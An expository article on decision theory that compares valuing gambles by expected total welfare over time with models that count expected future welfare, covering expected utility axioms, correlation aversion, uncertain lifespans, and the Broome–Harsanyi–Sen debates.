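# Total Welfare over Time and Expected Future Welfare in Utility Functions over Gambles

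## Welfare, utility and gambles that unfold over time

In decision theory, a gamble is an option whose result the agent cannot foresee with certainty. Many gambles unfold over time. A choice of career or medical treatment, for example, could lead to years of good or bad outcomes. An agent can value such a gamble by adding up the welfare at each date in each possible future, then averaging the totals according to their probabilities. An agent can also value good prospects in themselves, so that a year with good prospects is better than an otherwise identical year with bad ones. Whether the two approaches lead to different choices depends on how the agent values its prospects.

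### Welfare at a moment and over time

Momentary welfare (w_t) is how well things go for the agent at date t, excluding any value the agent gets from anticipating the future. Total welfare is momentary welfare summed over dates, or integrated if time is continuous. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that plots a person's pleasure as a curve over time, and he took the area under the curve between two dates as the person's happiness over that period. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, built a formal theory on this idea. They call the pleasure or distress of a moment "instant utility" and derive conditions under which the total for an episode is the integral of instant utility over time.

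Adding welfare levels requires a more informative measure than ranking them does. If a person can report only that Tuesday was better than Monday, there are no numbers to add. Kahneman and colleagues therefore require a neutral point, neither good nor bad, and for the plain integral they also require a scale on which differences between levels are meaningful. Sums of w_t require the same kind of scale. The measure Kahneman and colleagues use is hedonic, but momentary welfare could equally consist in health or achievement.

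They also include anticipation, the pleasure or distress that a person feels now because of what he or she expects later, in instant utility. Momentary welfare in the sense of w_t leaves it out, so that an agent's concern with its prospects can appear as a separate term.

### A gamble with three dates

A gamble over time is a probability distribution over whole courses of welfare. The probabilities can be the agent's degrees of belief or objective chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the mathematics does not require either interpretation.

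Gamble G unfolds over three dates, 0, 1 and 2. Welfare is 0 at dates 0 and 1, and either 100 or 0 at date 2, with equal probability. G therefore has two possible courses, (0, 0, 100) and (0, 0, 0). Its expected value is the probability-weighted average of their totals, 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, although neither course has a total of 50.

The payoff of G arrives at date 2, but the agent may learn the result earlier. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the payoff is 100 or nothing. An agent who sees the coin land at date 1 spends that date knowing which payoff is coming, while one who doesn't see it until date 2 spends date 1 with an even chance of each. Uncertainty resolves when the agent learns the result, and learning it at date 1 instead of date 2 doesn't change the amount at any date in either course of welfare.

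The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent finds as good as the gamble. For G, it is a sure level of welfare at date 2. An agent with a certainty equivalent of 50, which is G's expected value, is neutral towards risk in welfare. *Foundations of Risk Aversion* (2016) gives the classic definition of risk aversion as having a certainty equivalent below the gamble's expected value, so an agent with a certainty equivalent of 40 is averse to risk in welfare.

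### Expected utility

Early writers on gambling valued a gamble by its expected payout in money. Pascal did so in his 1654 letters to Fermat, as Thoma recounts in *Decision Theory*. But a fixed sum seems to bring less satisfaction to someone who already has a lot, and some imaginary gambles have an infinite expected payout, yet nobody would pay more than a modest price for them. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer independently proposed using expected utility instead.

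Thoma illustrates the calculation with a choice between a year on a boat in the Caribbean and a year at home. Staying home has utility 100. Sailing has utility 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, and the two are equally likely. The expected utility of sailing is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so the agent should sail.

The numbers in the example were given. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from an agent's preferences between gambles, if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. Stefánsson sets out five such axioms in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*.

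Completeness means that, for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it also finds A at least as good as C. An agent that violates transitivity could pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the gamble it started with and less money. Completeness is easier to doubt. In 1962, the game theorist Robert Aumann questioned whether rationality requires anyone to rank highly hypothetical prospects.

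Continuity concerns trade-offs between probability and value. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. It follows that a small enough chance of any outcome, however terrible, could be worth taking. Many people balk at accepting any chance of death for £10, but Stefánsson observes that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

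Under the independence axiom, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two is preferred. Critics attack this axiom more than any other. The economist Maurice Allais described a case where many people prefer a draw from 34 tickets that all pay £2,400 to a draw from 34 tickets of which 33 pay £2,500 and one pays nothing. After adding 66 blank tickets to each option, many of the same people switch to the £2,500 gamble. Both options gain the same blanks, so the switch violates independence. According to Stefánsson, most economists concede that expected utility can fail to describe how people choose, but still accept it as a standard of rational choice.

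The last axiom is the reduction of compound lotteries, under which only final probabilities matter. For example, a gamble that pays £5,000 for three heads in a row is as good as one that pays £5,000 for drawing the only yellow ball from an urn of eight. So if outcomes are described only by welfare at each date, an agent that obeys the axiom cannot care whether it sees G's coin at date 1 or date 2.

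Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent with preferences of this kind behaves as if it assigned every outcome a number, its utility, and always preferred the gamble with the higher expected utility. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, does not change the agent's choices. Ratios of differences in utility do not depend on the scale, and an observer can find them by offering the agent gambles. For example, if welfare 0 has utility 0 and welfare 100 has utility 1, and the agent finds a sure 50 exactly as good as a 75 per cent chance of 100 and a 25 per cent chance of 0, then 50 has utility 0.75. This agent prefers a sure 50 to G, because G offers only a 50 per cent chance of 100.

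### Why utility is not welfare

In that last case, half the welfare carries three quarters of the utility. This is not an error, because von Neumann–Morgenstern utility encodes an agent's choices between gambles, and those choices may not reflect how well things go for the agent. Kahneman and colleagues give an extreme example. A man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. His choices therefore assign the toasters equal utility, even though his experiences with them are quite different.

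Even without mistakes or forgetting, the shape of a utility function can have more than one source. A person whose utility function is concave, meaning that it rises ever more slowly, is averse to risk. *Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion* (1988) describes a decision maker who is indifferent between $1,500 for sure and an even chance of $5,000 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $2,500 on average. The $1,000 difference may arise because the first $2,500 would do this person far more good than the next $2,500, because the uncertainty itself makes the person nervous, or both.

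Two invented agents show that choices over money can completely hide the difference. Agent A derives welfare √m from m pounds and maximises expected welfare. Agent B derives welfare m from m pounds, so each pound does it equal good, but it maximises the expectation of √w, where w is its welfare. Both value an even chance of £100 or nothing at exactly £25, and they agree about every other money gamble too. They disagree about G because it pays in welfare. A's certainty equivalent for G is 50 and B's is 25. A third agent, with welfare m^(3/4) and utility w^(2/3), would also agree with them about money gambles but would value G at about 35.

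Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What’s in a u?*, make the separation precise with a thought experiment. They imagine a second good, a yardstick, which a person can trade against money when no risk is present. If m pounds together with y units of the yardstick are worth f(m) + y, then f measures what money is worth under certainty. They also require that the amount of yardstick a person holds never affects his or her choices between money gambles. Utility over money then has the form

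u(m) = g(f(m)),

where g is either a straight line or the exponential curve g(x) = (1 − e^(−αx))/α. Agent B's square root fails this requirement, so the result narrows the forms that a dislike of pure risk can take. The number α measures that dislike. Economists usually measure aversion to risk at a point by −u″/u′, the rate at which the curve bends relative to its slope, and on that measure

aversion in u = α × f′(m) + aversion in f.

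The first term on the right comes from the attitude to risk and the second from the diminishing value of money. From choices between money gambles, an observer can infer only the left-hand side. Separating the two terms requires other evidence, such as trades against something close to the ideal yardstick.

Many economists of the 1950s denied that there was a measurable utility separate from von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. According to *Expected utility* (2002), Kenneth Arrow called measurable utility under certainty "a meaningless concept", and Leonard Savage warned against confusing the two. Thoma calls the view that utility is only a convenient summary of preferences "constructivist". "Realists" take utility to be a psychological quantity, which today they usually identify with the strength of a desire.

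The same question divides moral philosophers. The economist John Harsanyi offered a proof that overall good is a sum of individual utilities, and Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that he had not connected utility in this sense with well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by denying that "well-being" has a precise quantitative content of its own. John Broome's argument linking utility to good is part of the same dispute. If Greaves is right, there is no fact about whether A or B dislikes risk in welfare until we fix the scale of welfare by other means, and anyone who proposes to add welfare across dates needs such a scale first.

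People may also dislike gambling as an activity. The economist Ken Binmore points out that the reduction axiom excludes any taste for gambling itself. He regards this as a strength, because a utility function that included the thrill of the casino would be no guide to choices without risk. Stefánsson presents this as a dilemma for defenders of the theory. They can admit that it has no room for such thrills and anxieties, or they can stop using its utilities to explain choices without risk.

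### Two models of value over time

An agent that values gambles by their expected total of welfare assigns each gamble the value

V = E[Σ_t w_t],

where E stands for the expected value and Σ_t for the sum over dates. G has value 50. Economists often add a discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, that shrinks later amounts. Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, give the discounted sum E[Σ_t β^t R_t], with R_t the reward at date t, as one example of how to combine rewards into a single lifetime value.

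An agent that also cares about its prospects at each date assigns

V = E[Σ_t v(w_t, E_t[Σ_{s>t} w_s])].

The inner expectation E_t is the average of later welfare given what the agent knows at date t. The function v rises with present welfare and with that average, which is the forward-looking term. In G, E_1 is 50 if the agent has not yet seen the coin, and 100 or 0 if it has. The date when this agent learns the result can therefore affect its valuation, even though it doesn't affect total welfare.

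The phrase "counting expected future welfare" is ambiguous, and on one reading the counting adds nothing to the total. Sargent and Stachurski describe an unemployed worker with two periods of working life. If she rejects today's offer, she receives unemployment pay c now and the better of c and a new wage offer W_2 later. Rejection is worth c + β E[max(c, W_2)], which includes an expectation about the future. This expression is just a way of calculating a discounted sum step by step, and it counts each payment once. Any agent that maximises expected total welfare can calculate the value of its options this way.

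The agent's preferences change if it adds a fixed fraction of expected later welfare to each date's score. Welfare at date 2 then also counts in part at dates 0 and 1, so the agent prefers a sure 50 at date 2 to a sure 50 at date 0. It remains indifferent between G and a sure 50 at date 2. If the agent instead adds the square root of expected later welfare, it also cares about when it sees the coin. If the coin stays hidden until date 2, the added term at date 1 is √50, or about 7.1. If the agent sees the coin at date 1, expected later welfare becomes 100 or 0, so the term is 10 or 0, which averages 5. The agent therefore prefers not to see the coin at date 1.

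What the expectation is about can also vary. An agent might care at each date about its later overall well-being (U_t), which already includes its outlook at that time, so distant welfare is counted many times. In recursive utility, today's value depends on today's welfare and the certainty equivalent of tomorrow's value, so the agent can apply its attitude to risk again at every date. "Expected future welfare" may also refer to anticipation, a pleasure or distress that the agent feels today. An agent that counts these feelings as part of its welfare on the day they occur can care a great deal about hope and dread and still maximise an expected total.

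## Valuing a gamble by its expected total of welfare

If time is continuous and an agent lives from date 0 to date T, its expected total of welfare is an integral,

V = E[∫₀ᵀ w(t) dt],

which is the expected area under the welfare curve. For example, a life with welfare 3 for four years and 5 for two more has a total of 3 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 22.

An agent that discounts in continuous time multiplies w(t) by e^(−δt) instead of β^t, where δ is the discount rate. At 5 per cent a year, welfare ten years from now counts for about 61 per cent as much as the same welfare today. For money, the interest rate determines the weight. In an example from Sargent and Stachurski, a firm facing an interest rate r values next year's profit at 1/(1 + r) times the same profit this year. Welfare earns no interest, so an agent needs another reason to discount it. One possible reason is mathematical. If the dates never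 end, the undiscounted sum cannot rank a constant welfare of 1 against a constant welfare of 2, because both add up to infinity. With β = 0.9, the discounted sums are 10 and 20.

Both versions are additive, which means the value of a course is a sum of terms, one for each date, and each term depends only on welfare at that date.

### Properties of the expected total

The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, so

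E[Σ_t β^t w_t] = Σ_t β^t E[w_t].

The agent can therefore calculate the expected welfare at each date and add up the results, without knowing how welfare at one date is related to welfare at another.

An agent that maximises expected total welfare is neutral towards risk in total welfare. It values an even chance of 200 or 0 the same as a sure total of 100. It may still be averse to risk in money. If the agent discounts future welfare, it is neutral towards risk in the discounted total.

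The date at which the agent learns the result also makes no difference, but only if the agent can't act on the news. Gamble G, which gives 100 or nothing at date 2, is worth 50 whether the agent sees the coin at date 1 or at date 2. Suppose instead that at date 1 the agent can exchange G for a sure 40 at date 2. Without seeing the coin, it keeps G, which is worth 50. If it sees the coin first, it keeps the 100 when it has won and takes the 40 when it has lost, so the expected total rises to 70 and the early news is worth 20.

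### Good dates together or apart

Gamble A gives welfare of (100, 100) or (0, 0) over two dates, with equal chances. Gamble B gives (100, 0) or (0, 100), also with equal chances. Both gambles give an even chance of 100 at each date, so both have an expected total of 100. An agent that maximises expected total welfare is indifferent between them, even though B guarantees 100 at one date and A could give 0 at both. Discounting the second date by a factor β doesn't change this, since both gambles are then worth 50 + 50β.

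An agent that maximises the expected square root of the total prefers B to A. For A, the expected square root is 0.5 × √200 + 0.5 × √0 = √50, or about 7.07, so the agent finds A as good as a sure total of 50. B's total is 100 whichever course occurs, so its expected square root is √100 = 10.

The preference for B is correlation aversion. The economist Scott Richard described it in 1975 as preferring some of the best and some of the worst to a chance of all the best or all the worst. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, calls it "temporal risk aversion" and shows how it arises when an agent maximises E[φ(Σ_t w_t)], where φ is an increasing function. An agent with a concave φ prefers B, one with a linear φ is indifferent, and one with a convex φ prefers A. For example, an agent that maximises the expected square of the total values A as much as a sure total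 of about 141.

A concave function at each date instead makes an agent dislike both gambles equally. An agent that maximises the expectation of √w_1 + √w_2 values A at 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 and B at 10 whichever outcome occurs, but it values a sure (50, 50) at about 14.1. It is indifferent between A and B because its value is still a sum of terms for separate dates. Bommier points out that economists who studied risk aversion and uncertain lifetimes had usually varied the curvature of the function at each date, which does not change the agent's attitude to correlation. Following a 1974 analysis by Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman, he makes an agent more averse to risk by applying a concave function to its lifetime utility as a whole, which leaves its ranking of sure courses unchanged.

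However, a drawback of taking a concave function of the total is that the agent's past welfare can affect its choices about the future. Consider an agent that maximises the expected square root of its lifetime total and faces an even chance of 100 or 0. If its total so far is 0, the gamble is as good as a sure 25. If its total so far is 300, the gamble is as good as a sure 48 or so, because the square root function is nearly straight between 300 and 400. An exponential function, φ(x) = 1 − e^(−kx), avoids this problem because past welfare multiplies all differences in expected value between future options by the same factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

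With either function, the agent still assigns one utility to each complete course and averages those utilities, weighted by probability, so it doesn't care when it learns the result. Correlation aversion therefore doesn't require a forward-looking term.

### Gambles on the length of life

The difference between a total and a concave function of the total matters more when the gamble is over how long the agent lives. Suppose welfare is 1 in every year of life, and the agent can have either 20 years for sure or an even chance of 10 or 32 years.

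| What the agent maximises in expectation | Value of 20 years | Value of the gamble | Sure lifespan as good as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 20 | 21 | 21 years |
| Square root of total welfare | 4.47 | 4.41 | 19.4 years |
| Total welfare discounted at 5 per cent a year | 12.6 | 11.9 | 18.1 years |

The agent that maximises the undiscounted total takes the gamble, and the other two refuse it. The discounting agent refuses because the years it could gain are far away. The ten years it might lose, between years 10 and 20, are worth 4.8 to it today, while the twelve it might gain, between years 20 and 32, are worth only 3.3.

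An observer could easily mistake discounting for a dislike of risk. With welfare of 1 a year, the discounted value of T years is (1 − e^(−0.05T))/0.05. An agent that doesn't discount, but applies the concave function φ(x) = (1 − e^(−0.05x))/0.05 to its total welfare, gives each lifespan the same value as the discounting agent does, so the two agree about every gamble on length of life at that level of welfare.

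The two agents differ in other choices. The discounting agent prefers (100, 0) for sure to (0, 100) for sure, whereas the agent with the concave function is indifferent. If welfare rises from 1 to 2 in every year, the discounting agent still finds the gamble as good as 18.1 years, but for the agent with the exponential function the equivalent falls to 15.9 years, because twice as much welfare is at stake in each year.

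Most economic work on uncertain lifetimes follows a 1965 paper by Menahem Yaari. If s(t) is the probability that the agent is still alive at time t, the expected discounted total is

V = ∫ s(t) e^(−δt) w(t) dt.

In the gamble above, s(t) is 1 for the first ten years and 0.5 for the next 22, so without discounting the value is 10 + 11 = 21. When welfare is 1 throughout life, the undiscounted value is life expectancy. Bommier (2006), in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice*, argues that this approach amounts to a strong assumption of risk neutrality about length of life. That is exactly right when δ is zero. When δ is positive, the agent is risk neutral about discounted years and is reluctant to gamble on calendar years only because it discounts. *Evidence on individual preferences for longevity risk* (2015) reports a survey of Americans in which roughly 75 per cent of respondents were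 not risk neutral about length of life.

### Impatience from the risk of death

Discounting can produce what looks like risk aversion, but the risk of death can also make an agent appear to discount when it does not. Suppose an agent is certain to be alive at date 0, has an even chance of being alive at date 1, and has welfare of 100 at any date when it is alive. If it maximises the undiscounted expected total, a small amount of extra welfare at date 1 is worth half as much as the same amount at date 0, because the agent has only an even chance of being alive to enjoy it.

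If the agent maximises the expected square root of the total, extra welfare at date 1 is worth only about 41 per cent as much as extra welfare at date 0. Extra welfare at date 0 improves both the short life and the long one, and it raises the square root more in the short life because the total there is lower. More welfare early on partly protects the agent against a life that is both short and poor, so the agent looks impatient even though it gives every date equal weight.

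Bommier works this out in continuous time. In the additive model, the rate at which a person discounts the future at a given age is the risk of death at that age plus a rate of pure time preference, which is impatience that would exist even without risk. His alternative has no pure time preference, but if momentary welfare is positive and φ is concave, the discount rate still exceeds the risk of death, and a more concave φ raises it further. He also proves that if there is some risk of death at every age and the pattern of mortality is fixed, his model can match any additive model with non-negative time preference as closely as one likes. Observing how people in one such population save and spend therefore cannot show that the additive model is correct.

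The models respond differently to changes in mortality. Bommier set each one so that a 30-year-old American in 1937 would discount at 4 per cent a year, then replaced the 1937 death rates with those of later years. By 1960, the discount rate had fallen by only 0.25 percentage points in the additive model, compared with 1.74 points with an exponential φ and 1.93 with a power function. After 1960, the risk of death at 30 declined only slightly but life expectancy continued to rise, so a 30-year-old stood to lose more years of life by dying. The discount rates in the exponential and power versions therefore rose slightly.

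Some evidence fits the alternative. Bommier cites Lawrance's 1991 analysis of American household data and a 2001 study by Warner and Pleeter of military personnel who chose between lump sums and pensions. Both found higher discount rates among less educated and poorer people, who also tend to die younger, and the discount rates differed much more than the death rates did. The additive model cannot explain this without further assumptions, but such assumptions aren't far-fetched. Bommier mentions that discounting might depend on ill health, and poorer people may also need cash sooner.

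The choice of model affects how much a society should spend on preventing early deaths. Suppose one programme saves a person from dying at 20 and another saves a person from dying at 60, and both people then live to 80. With constant welfare and no discounting, the first rescue adds three times as much total welfare. Measured by the square root of the total, it is worth 3.7 times as much, because the square root gives more weight to welfare added to a low total. Bommier and Villeneuve (2008), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, estimate that current practice gives too little weight to reducing the risk of death for the young. Their correction is larger than the one from counting years of life saved instead of lives.

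### Total against average

An agent could instead divide total welfare by the length of life and maximise the expected average. The total and the average rank gambles identically if every possible life has the same length, but can rank them differently if length varies. At a constant welfare of 1, the average is 1 whether the agent lives for 10, 20 or 32 years, so an agent that maximises the expected average is indifferent between the sure lifespan, the gamble and a life of only one year.

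If the level of welfare varies too, the average can favour a gamble with a much lower expected total. Suppose the agent can have 40 years at welfare 5, or an even chance of 10 years at welfare 8 and 40 years at welfare 4. The gamble has a higher expected average than the certain option (6 rather than 5) but a lower expected total (120 rather than 200). The expected average gives the gamble's two possible lives equal weight, although one is four times as long as the other.

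In *Aggregating utility across time*, a 2024 blog post, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives further counterexamples to averaging. If lives are ranked by their average welfare, a long life at −10 is better than a single stage at −11. Similarly, a life of six happy stages at 10 is better if it ends with one miserable stage at −5 than if it ends with three tolerable stages at 3. The life with the miserable ending has the higher average, about 7.9 compared with 7.7, but the lower total, 55 compared with 69.

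Schwarz is just as critical of the total, because a long enough life that is barely worth living has a higher total than a short, happy one. Eleven stages at 1 total 11, more than a single stage at 10. Taking the square root of the total doesn't help, since any increasing function of the total ranks lives without risk in the same order as the total does. Discounting can reverse the ranking. With β = 0.9, the long life is worth about 6.9 from its start, less than the short life's 10.

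The example also depends on the zero point. If we subtract 2 from every stage, the long life totals −11 and the short one totals 8. Moving the zero doesn't change the ranking of lives of the same length, because every total changes by the same amount. But when length varies, an agent that maximises the total has to know where zero is, because that is the level at which more life adds nothing. The average doesn't need a zero point because it ignores how long a life is.

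People's memories of unpleasant experiences resemble an average more than a total. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, yet 69 per cent chose to repeat it. Their choices fit a rule that averages the worst moment and the final moments and nearly ignores duration. However, when people compare descriptions of a long and a short trial, they almost always choose the one with less pain. The experiment therefore only weakly supports averaging as a standard of good choice.

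### From Edgeworth's curve to axioms

In *Mathematical psychics*, Edgeworth imagined a machine that records pleasure, which he called a "hedonimeter". He pictured its index sinking close to zero for hours and occasionally shooting up. The area under the curve of the index over time puts the long dull hours and the brief peaks on one scale, but he offered no proof that this area was the right measure.

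The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the discounted integral in 1937, with utility from consumption in place of pleasure. He did not derive it either. Harvey and Østerdal (2005) explain in *Preferences Between Continuous Streams of Events* that he assumed a person maximises such an integral so that he could infer the person's utility from how they spread consumption over time. Fiévet (2022) likewise concludes in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson's paper was mainly about measuring utility and dealt with choice over time only indirectly.

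In 1960, Tjalling Koopmans derived a discounted sum for events at equally spaced dates from conditions on preferences. Harvey and Østerdal do the same for continuous time and allow the weights to follow any pattern, including one that falls more slowly than exponential discounting. A central condition in their proof is independence between periods, which means that if two courses of events are identical during some interval, what happens then doesn't affect which course the agent prefers.

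Kahneman and colleagues base their theory of total pleasure on three axioms.

- Adding a neutral period to an experience does not change its total.
- Raising the level of pleasure at any moment never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

The average violates the neutral-period axiom, since an hour of feeling nothing after an hour of pleasure halves it. All three axioms hold exactly when total utility ranks experiences by ∫ v(u(t)) dt, where u(t) is the pleasure at time t and v is a function that never falls and has v(0) = 0. With v, intense pleasure can count for more or less than its reported level.

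Replacing the axiom about parts with a stronger one gives Edgeworth's plain area. Under the stronger axiom, if two experiences both improve by the same amount for the same length of time, their ranking must stay the same. Take an experience with pleasure x in its first half and 0 in its second. Raising either half by ε must be equally good, so v(x + ε) = v(x) + v(ε). An increase of ε is then worth the same at every starting level, so v is linear.

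Neither the order of moments nor their date affects the result. Kahneman and colleagues reject discounting because nobody evaluates the total from a particular point in time. They also anticipate the objection that moments interact. For example, whether someone would enjoy a strenuous afternoon walk depends on whether they spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. They answer that the measure of pleasure during the walk must already include the effect of the morning. This preserves the axiom about parts but demands a lot of the measurement. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, argues that the separability of periods and time neutrality both raise philosophical problems that may justify reconsidering them.

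Someone can accept all of these axioms without maximising the expected total. The axioms only constrain how to rank experiences that are certain to happen, and the square root of the integral gives the same ranking as the integral itself. In an appendix, Kahneman and colleagues add an axiom that the total utility of two successive experiences is the sum of their totals. This rules out the square root as a measure of total utility, but it still doesn't involve probabilities. An agent could accept it, measure every life by the integral, and prefer B to A because the agent is averse to risk in total welfare. To derive indifference between A and B, one must also assume that the agent's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility increases linearly with total welfare.

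## Does the value of each moment fix the value of a gamble over a life?

An agent that measures a life by its total welfare can still be risk-averse about that total. Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, gives an argument that would rule this out. It starts from what is better for a person at each date and arrives at a sum over the whole life.

Economists had developed utility theory for preferences. In *Weighing goods*, Broome (1991) applies it to a person's "good", which here means the same as welfare. This covers people whether or not their preferences determine what is good for them.

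### Harsanyi's theorem with dates in place of people

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that betterness overall and betterness for each person both satisfy the axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that a gamble is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and that gambles are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone. As Greaves sets out the result, it follows that overall value is a sum of individual utilities, provided we choose each person's scale suitably. Broome replaces the people with the dates of one life, which gives three premises.

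- Betterness for the person's life as a whole satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- Betterness for the person at each date satisfies them too.
- If two gambles are equally good for the person at every date, they are equally good for the whole life. If one is better at some date and worse at none, it is better for the whole life.

Broome calls the third premise the principle of temporal good.

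The proof is short when there are only two dates. Let U(x, y) be the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of a life with welfare x at date 1 and y at date 2, and set U(0, 0) = 0. One gamble gives (x, y) or (0, 0) with equal chances, and another gives (x, 0) or (0, y) with equal chances. Both offer an even chance of x or 0 at date 1 and an even chance of y or 0 at date 2, so they are equally good at each date. By the principle of temporal good, they are equally good overall, so

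0.5 U(x, y) + 0.5 U(0, 0) = 0.5 U(x, 0) + 0.5 U(0, y).

Because U(0, 0) = 0, it follows that U(x, y) = U(x, 0) + U(0, y). The utility of the life is therefore a sum with one term for each date.

The principle also implies that, when welfare at date 2 is fixed at 0, the whole-life ranking of gambles over date 1 matches the ranking by what is better at date 1. Two utility functions that rank every gamble alike can differ only in their zero and their unit. U(x, 0) is therefore a positive multiple of u_1(x), the utility that represents betterness at date 1, if we set u_1(0) = 0. With any number of dates, the result is

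U = Σ_t a_t u_t(w_t),

where every weight a_t is positive.

We can't tell from the weights whether each date matters equally, because the unit of each u_t is arbitrary. Doubling the unit at one date halves its utilities and doubles its weight. An agent that discounts later welfare also satisfies all three premises. Greaves accepts the parallel criticism that Harsanyi's theorem supports at most a weighted sum of people's welfare. Equal weights require a common scale for welfare at different dates and a further premise that it doesn't matter which date has which level of welfare.

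### From a sum of utilities to a sum of welfare

The theorem also leaves the shape of each u_t open. An agent that maximises the expectation of √w_1 + √w_2 satisfies the three premises, yet it prefers a sure 50 at date 1 to an even chance of 100 or 0 at that date. Deriving expected total welfare requires the further premise that utility at each date increases linearly with welfare. Broome attributes the general idea to Daniel Bernoulli, whose hypothesis is that the best gamble for a person is the one with the highest expected good, which makes the person neutral towards risk in good.

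Sen and Weymark object that Harsanyi never justified this step. Any increasing function of a person's utility ranks sure outcomes in the same order, and one of these functions might be the correct measure of welfare instead. Sen granted that von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers help to predict choices under uncertainty, but saw no obligation to use them whenever one talks about welfare. Harsanyi replied that Sen would still choose policies by adding up these numbers and merely refuse to call them welfare. Harsanyi called this a "camouflage operation".

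Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but that the point has too little content to count against him. She compares it to asking whether a cubic package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the face area or volume. The ordinary use of "big" determines which package is bigger, but not which of these measures is meant. If "well-being" is similar, Harsanyi was free to make it precise by adopting the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale.

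Broome likewise doubts, in a passage that Greaves quotes, that we have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one thing is than another. He replies to the objection by looking at how goods weigh against each other, both across the possible results of a gamble and across dates. Under the principle of temporal good, the same utilities determine both kinds of weighing, so he takes them to measure good itself.

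The two kinds of weighing agree for the agent that uses √w_1 + √w_2. It finds an even chance of 100 or 0 at date 1 as good as a sure 25 at that date. Without risk, it finds (100, 0) as good as (25, 25), because 10 + 0 = 5 + 5. By both tests, 25 lies halfway between 0 and 100. Broome can conclude that the original scale was wrong and that the amount of good at a date is √w. Sen can insist that w was right and that this agent dislikes both risk and uneven lives. But he then needs other evidence for the scale, and in an imaginary dialogue he appeals to introspection.

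Anyone who accepts the three premises and also measures lifetime welfare by the total w_1 + w_2 must be risk-neutral about that total. By the theorem, an extra unit of welfare at date 2 adds the same utility whatever happened at date 1. Since U must be an increasing function of the total alone, the extra unit adds the same utility at every total, so U is linear in the total. Someone who rejects risk neutrality must therefore deny that (100, 0) is as good as (50, 50), or give up one of the premises about gambles.

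None of this makes Bernoulli's hypothesis true by definition. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome advises moral philosophers not to use "utility" to mean a person's good, because this leads to mistakes. If the word also has that meaning, the claim that utility measures good looks trivial and seems to need no argument.

### One utility function, several explanations

Bernoulli corrected the idea that people should be neutral towards risk in money, but he kept the neutrality and applied it to welfare instead. Dietrich (2022), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, drops it. He shows that the same concave utility function over wealth could arise in four ways:

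- Each extra dollar adds the same welfare, and the person is averse to risk in welfare.
- Each extra dollar adds less welfare than the one before, and the person is neutral towards risk in welfare.
- Extra dollars add slightly less welfare each time, and the person is slightly averse to risk in welfare.
- Each extra dollar adds more welfare than the one before, but the person is so averse to risk in welfare that utility is still concave.

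The fourth case can be extreme. Suppose a person gets welfare m² from m pounds and maximises the expectation of w^(1/4). Their utility over money is then √m, the same as for agents A and B. But A and B valued gamble G at 50 and 25, while this person would value it at only about 6.

Dietrich replaces neutrality with the assumption that a person's attitude to risk in welfare is constant. If every possible result of a gamble improves by the same amount of welfare, the guaranteed welfare level that is as good as the gamble rises by that amount. For example, if an even chance of 1 or 2 is as good as a guaranteed 1.4, an even chance of 2 or 3 is as good as a guaranteed 2.4. Bernoulli's neutrality is the special case in which these guaranteed levels are 1.5 and 2.5. Dietrich concludes that Harsanyi assumed without argument that society should be neutral towards risk in welfare even if its members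 are not.

His assumption conflicts with the principle of temporal good if it is applied to total welfare over a life. A constant aversion to risk in the total gives a utility function such as 1 − e^(−kx), where x is the total and k is positive. This function does not split into a sum of separate terms for each date, so an agent that measures lifetime welfare by the total must reject the principle to keep a constant aversion to risk. Dietrich's cases do not refute Broome, but they show that the principle rules out any aversion to risk in one's own lifetime total, even a constant one.

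### The same chances at every date

A correlation-averse agent rejects the principle. Suppose gamble A gives (100, 100) or (0, 0), and gamble B gives (100, 0) or (0, 100). Both offer the same chances at each date, but the agent prefers B. In the two-date proof, additivity follows from treating such gambles as equally good, so someone who prefers B has no reason to accept the proof.

A defender of the principle can point out that this preference can lead the agent to choose a gamble that is worse at every date. If the prize in B fell from 100 to 60, B would give a sure total of 60. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its total would still prefer B, because it values A only as much as a sure total of 50. But at each date, A offers an even chance of 100, while B offers the same chance of 60.

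The critic can answer that dates have no interests of their own. A gamble that is worse for everyone gives each person a reason to object, but the dates in a life all belong to one person, and she may reasonably want to avoid a life with nothing good in it. The chances at each date, taken separately, do not show how likely it is that two dates will both be bad. This seems a good reason to doubt that rationality requires the principle, although it does not show that rationality requires correlation aversion either.

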